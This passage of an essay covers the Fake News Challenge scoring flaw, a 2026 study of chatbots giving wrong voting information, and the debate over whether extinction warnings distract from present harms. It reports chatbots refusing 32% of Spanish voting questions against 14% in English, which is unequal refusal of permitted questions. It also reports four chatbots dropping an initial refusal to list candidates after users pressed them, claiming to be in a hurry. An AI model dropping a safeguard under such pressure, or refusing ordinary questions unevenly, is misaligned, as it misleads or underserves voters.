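Each system in the contest received a headline and the text of an article, and had to choose one of four labels. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the labels with the headline "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams". An article is labelled *agrees* if it reports the flooding and the opened dams as fact, *discusses* if it gives the Palestinian officials' account and then Israel's denial without taking a side, and *disagrees* if it leads with the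 Israeli statement that there are no dams in southern Israel. An article about Apple's "Hairgate" is labelled *unrelated*.

The organisers took their material from Emergent, a project that tracked and debunked rumours. They used 300 claims with 5 to 20 articles each, and combined headlines and articles into 75,385 labelled pairs. They made the unrelated pairs by matching headlines at random with articles on other topics. They kept 100 of the 300 topics for the final test and added 266 new pairs, because teams could have looked up Emergent's answers online. Fifty teams took part.

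A system earned a quarter of a point for correctly deciding whether the headline and article were related. If they were, it earned another three-quarters of a point for identifying the right stance. For the article with the Israeli denial, "disagree" would earn 1 point, "discuss" or "agree" 0.25, and "unrelated" nothing. A system could earn at most 0.25 on the Apple article, since it has no stance to identify. The final score was the share of available points earned, and the Talos team won with 0.820.

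### What the score concealed

The organisers gave extra weight to stance because about 728 of every 1,000 pairs were unrelated, and those were easy to identify. The related pairs were also badly unbalanced, with about 177 discussing the headline, 74 agreeing with it and only 20 disagreeing.

Imagine a system that separates related from unrelated pairs perfectly and then answers "discuss" every time. Per 1,000 pairs it would earn

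728 × 0.25 + 177 × 1 + 94 × 0.25 = 382.5 points

out of a possible 453, for a score of 0.84. On the contest's own test data, where the mix was slightly different, Hanselowski and colleagues put the figure at 0.833, which beats the winner. Yet this system would never identify an article that contradicts a headline, and that is probably the article a fact-checker most wants to find. Missing all 20 disagreements would cost it only 15 points.

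Hanselowski and colleagues propose scoring each label separately with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here precision (*P*) is the share of a system's uses of a label that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the true cases of that label that the system finds. They average the four results, so the rare label counts as much as the common ones.

| System | Contest score | Average F1 | F1 for "disagree" |
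|---|---|---|---|
| Talos (first place) | 0.820 | 0.582 | 0.035 |
| Athene (second place) | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| UCLMR (third place) | 0.817 | 0.583 | 0.114 |
| Always "discuss" if related | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Five human raters, combined | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

The winning system came within four points of the human raters on the contest score, but it was 17 points behind them on average F1 and hardly ever recognised disagreement. The systems relied heavily on shared words and on cues such as "reports" or "allegedly", so they missed disbelief expressed without a word like "false" or "hoax".

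Hanselowski had a stake in the result because his team, Athene, finishes first under the new measure. But anyone can check the arithmetic for the system that always answers "discuss", so the criticism of the contest score doesn't depend on trusting him.

The labels caused some of the difficulty. The five raters judged 200 pairs, and their agreement was 0.686 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the unrelated pairs, it fell to 0.218. The raters often could not agree on whether an article discussed a claim or supported it, which a better scoring rule would not fix.

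People can measure even a measurable problem badly, and in this contest fifty teams spent months competing for the wrong score. But the data and the winners' code were public, so about a year later other researchers could rerun the systems, find the fault and propose a repair. Engineers like problems that can be checked and corrected this way. Nobody can do the same for a P(doom), so it is easier to make progress on false news than on extinction, though that doesn't mean false news is more important.

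### From fake video to wrong voting dates

Pomerleau told MediaShift that a later challenge might include multimedia, which he considered closer to what fact-checkers deal with every day. Rao moved in that direction at the AI Foundation, and he discussed artificial content in the TWIML AI podcast interview *Fighting Fake News and Deep Fakes with Machine Learning with Delip Rao* (2019). According to his Office Hours profile, his team generated content for conversational systems. He was therefore helping to build the kind of technology whose misuse worried him. This is common in the field, since people who make convincing fakes learn how to detect them.

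At Penn he has turned to errors in scientific text and in the output of language models. Besides the study of false citations, he has worked with colleagues on extracting claims from scientific text so that others can verify them. He has also worked on detecting mistakes in a model's chain of reasoning, where one early error can invalidate every later step.

Users meet the same kind of error when they ask a chatbot for a fact. In October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good published a study of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could mislead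 a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the questions would resemble what people ask.

The rate varied widely between services. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample contained about the same number of answers from each service, the other four must have averaged about 7%. A voter's risk therefore depends on which service they use, and the overall figure could be too high or too low for the public as a whole. The services refused, failed or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

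McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the story and adds the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used its developer interface. The non-profit said its own comparison with the web version had produced similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

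NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first, but four listed candidates after two or three more prompts, in most cases after the user said they were in a hurry. OpenAI objected that few voters use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic estimated that requests for voting recommendations appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September.

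These figures measure wrong answers. The actual harm is the number of people who relied on a wrong date and failed to vote, which nobody has counted. The problem is still much easier to work on than extinction. Election offices publish the correct deadlines, so a program could look them up and a model could correct its draft against them, much as Rao and Callison-Burch did with citations.

### The distraction argument

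Critics often say that the extinction warnings draw attention away from harms like these. Techdirt quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called the pause letter's questions about losing control of civilisation "nonsense" and "ridiculous". Narayanan accepted the long-term concerns as valid but complained that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms, including security risks.

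The argument is that talk of extinction uses some of the limited supply of public attention, money and legislators' time, that a good part of these would otherwise go to present harms, which deserve them more, and that people should therefore talk less about extinction.

This argument doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. The claim that present harms deserve more attention than extinction does depends on a judgement about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% within a decade could agree that attention is scarce and conclude that wrong voting dates are the distraction. The disagreement here is mostly about the size of each danger.

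Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because such a system would run into many physical limits. It also argues that researchers who deal with tangible problems will reduce existential risk along the way, without anyone making it a global priority. If that is right, little is lost by putting present harms first, even if the existential danger is real. But the argument holds only if the danger grows out of problems people can already see, and if there is time to correct mistakes. It would fail if a system became uncontrollable before anyone had noticed smaller versions of the fault.

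The claim that one worry crowds out the other is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked the participants how much various dangers worried them.

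The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. Participants worried more about these immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes describes the result fairly, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

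The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as refuting the distraction claim. It also objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used when she announced the paper. The phrase arguably makes the result more credible, since a researcher with little sympathy for extinction warnings had no obvious reason to conclude that they aren't a distraction.

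Other evidence suggests that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern about AI more than those about extinction. They want more public involvement in AI policy and argue that campaigns built on extinction have failed to produce it. Their result makes it harder to believe that extinction talk has captured the public's attention, though it also suggests that money spent on such campaigns could have done more elsewhere.

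Neither study tests the argument as it applies to institutions. A survey participant can rate two dangers as very worrying without choosing between them, but foundations have limited money to grant and legislatures have limited time for hearings. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the warnings of 2023 changed what funders supported or which bills legislators passed. Researchers would have to compare grants and legislation before and after the warnings, and estimate what would have happened without them. That estimate is difficult because ChatGPT had drawn new attention to every kind of AI risk only a few months earlier.
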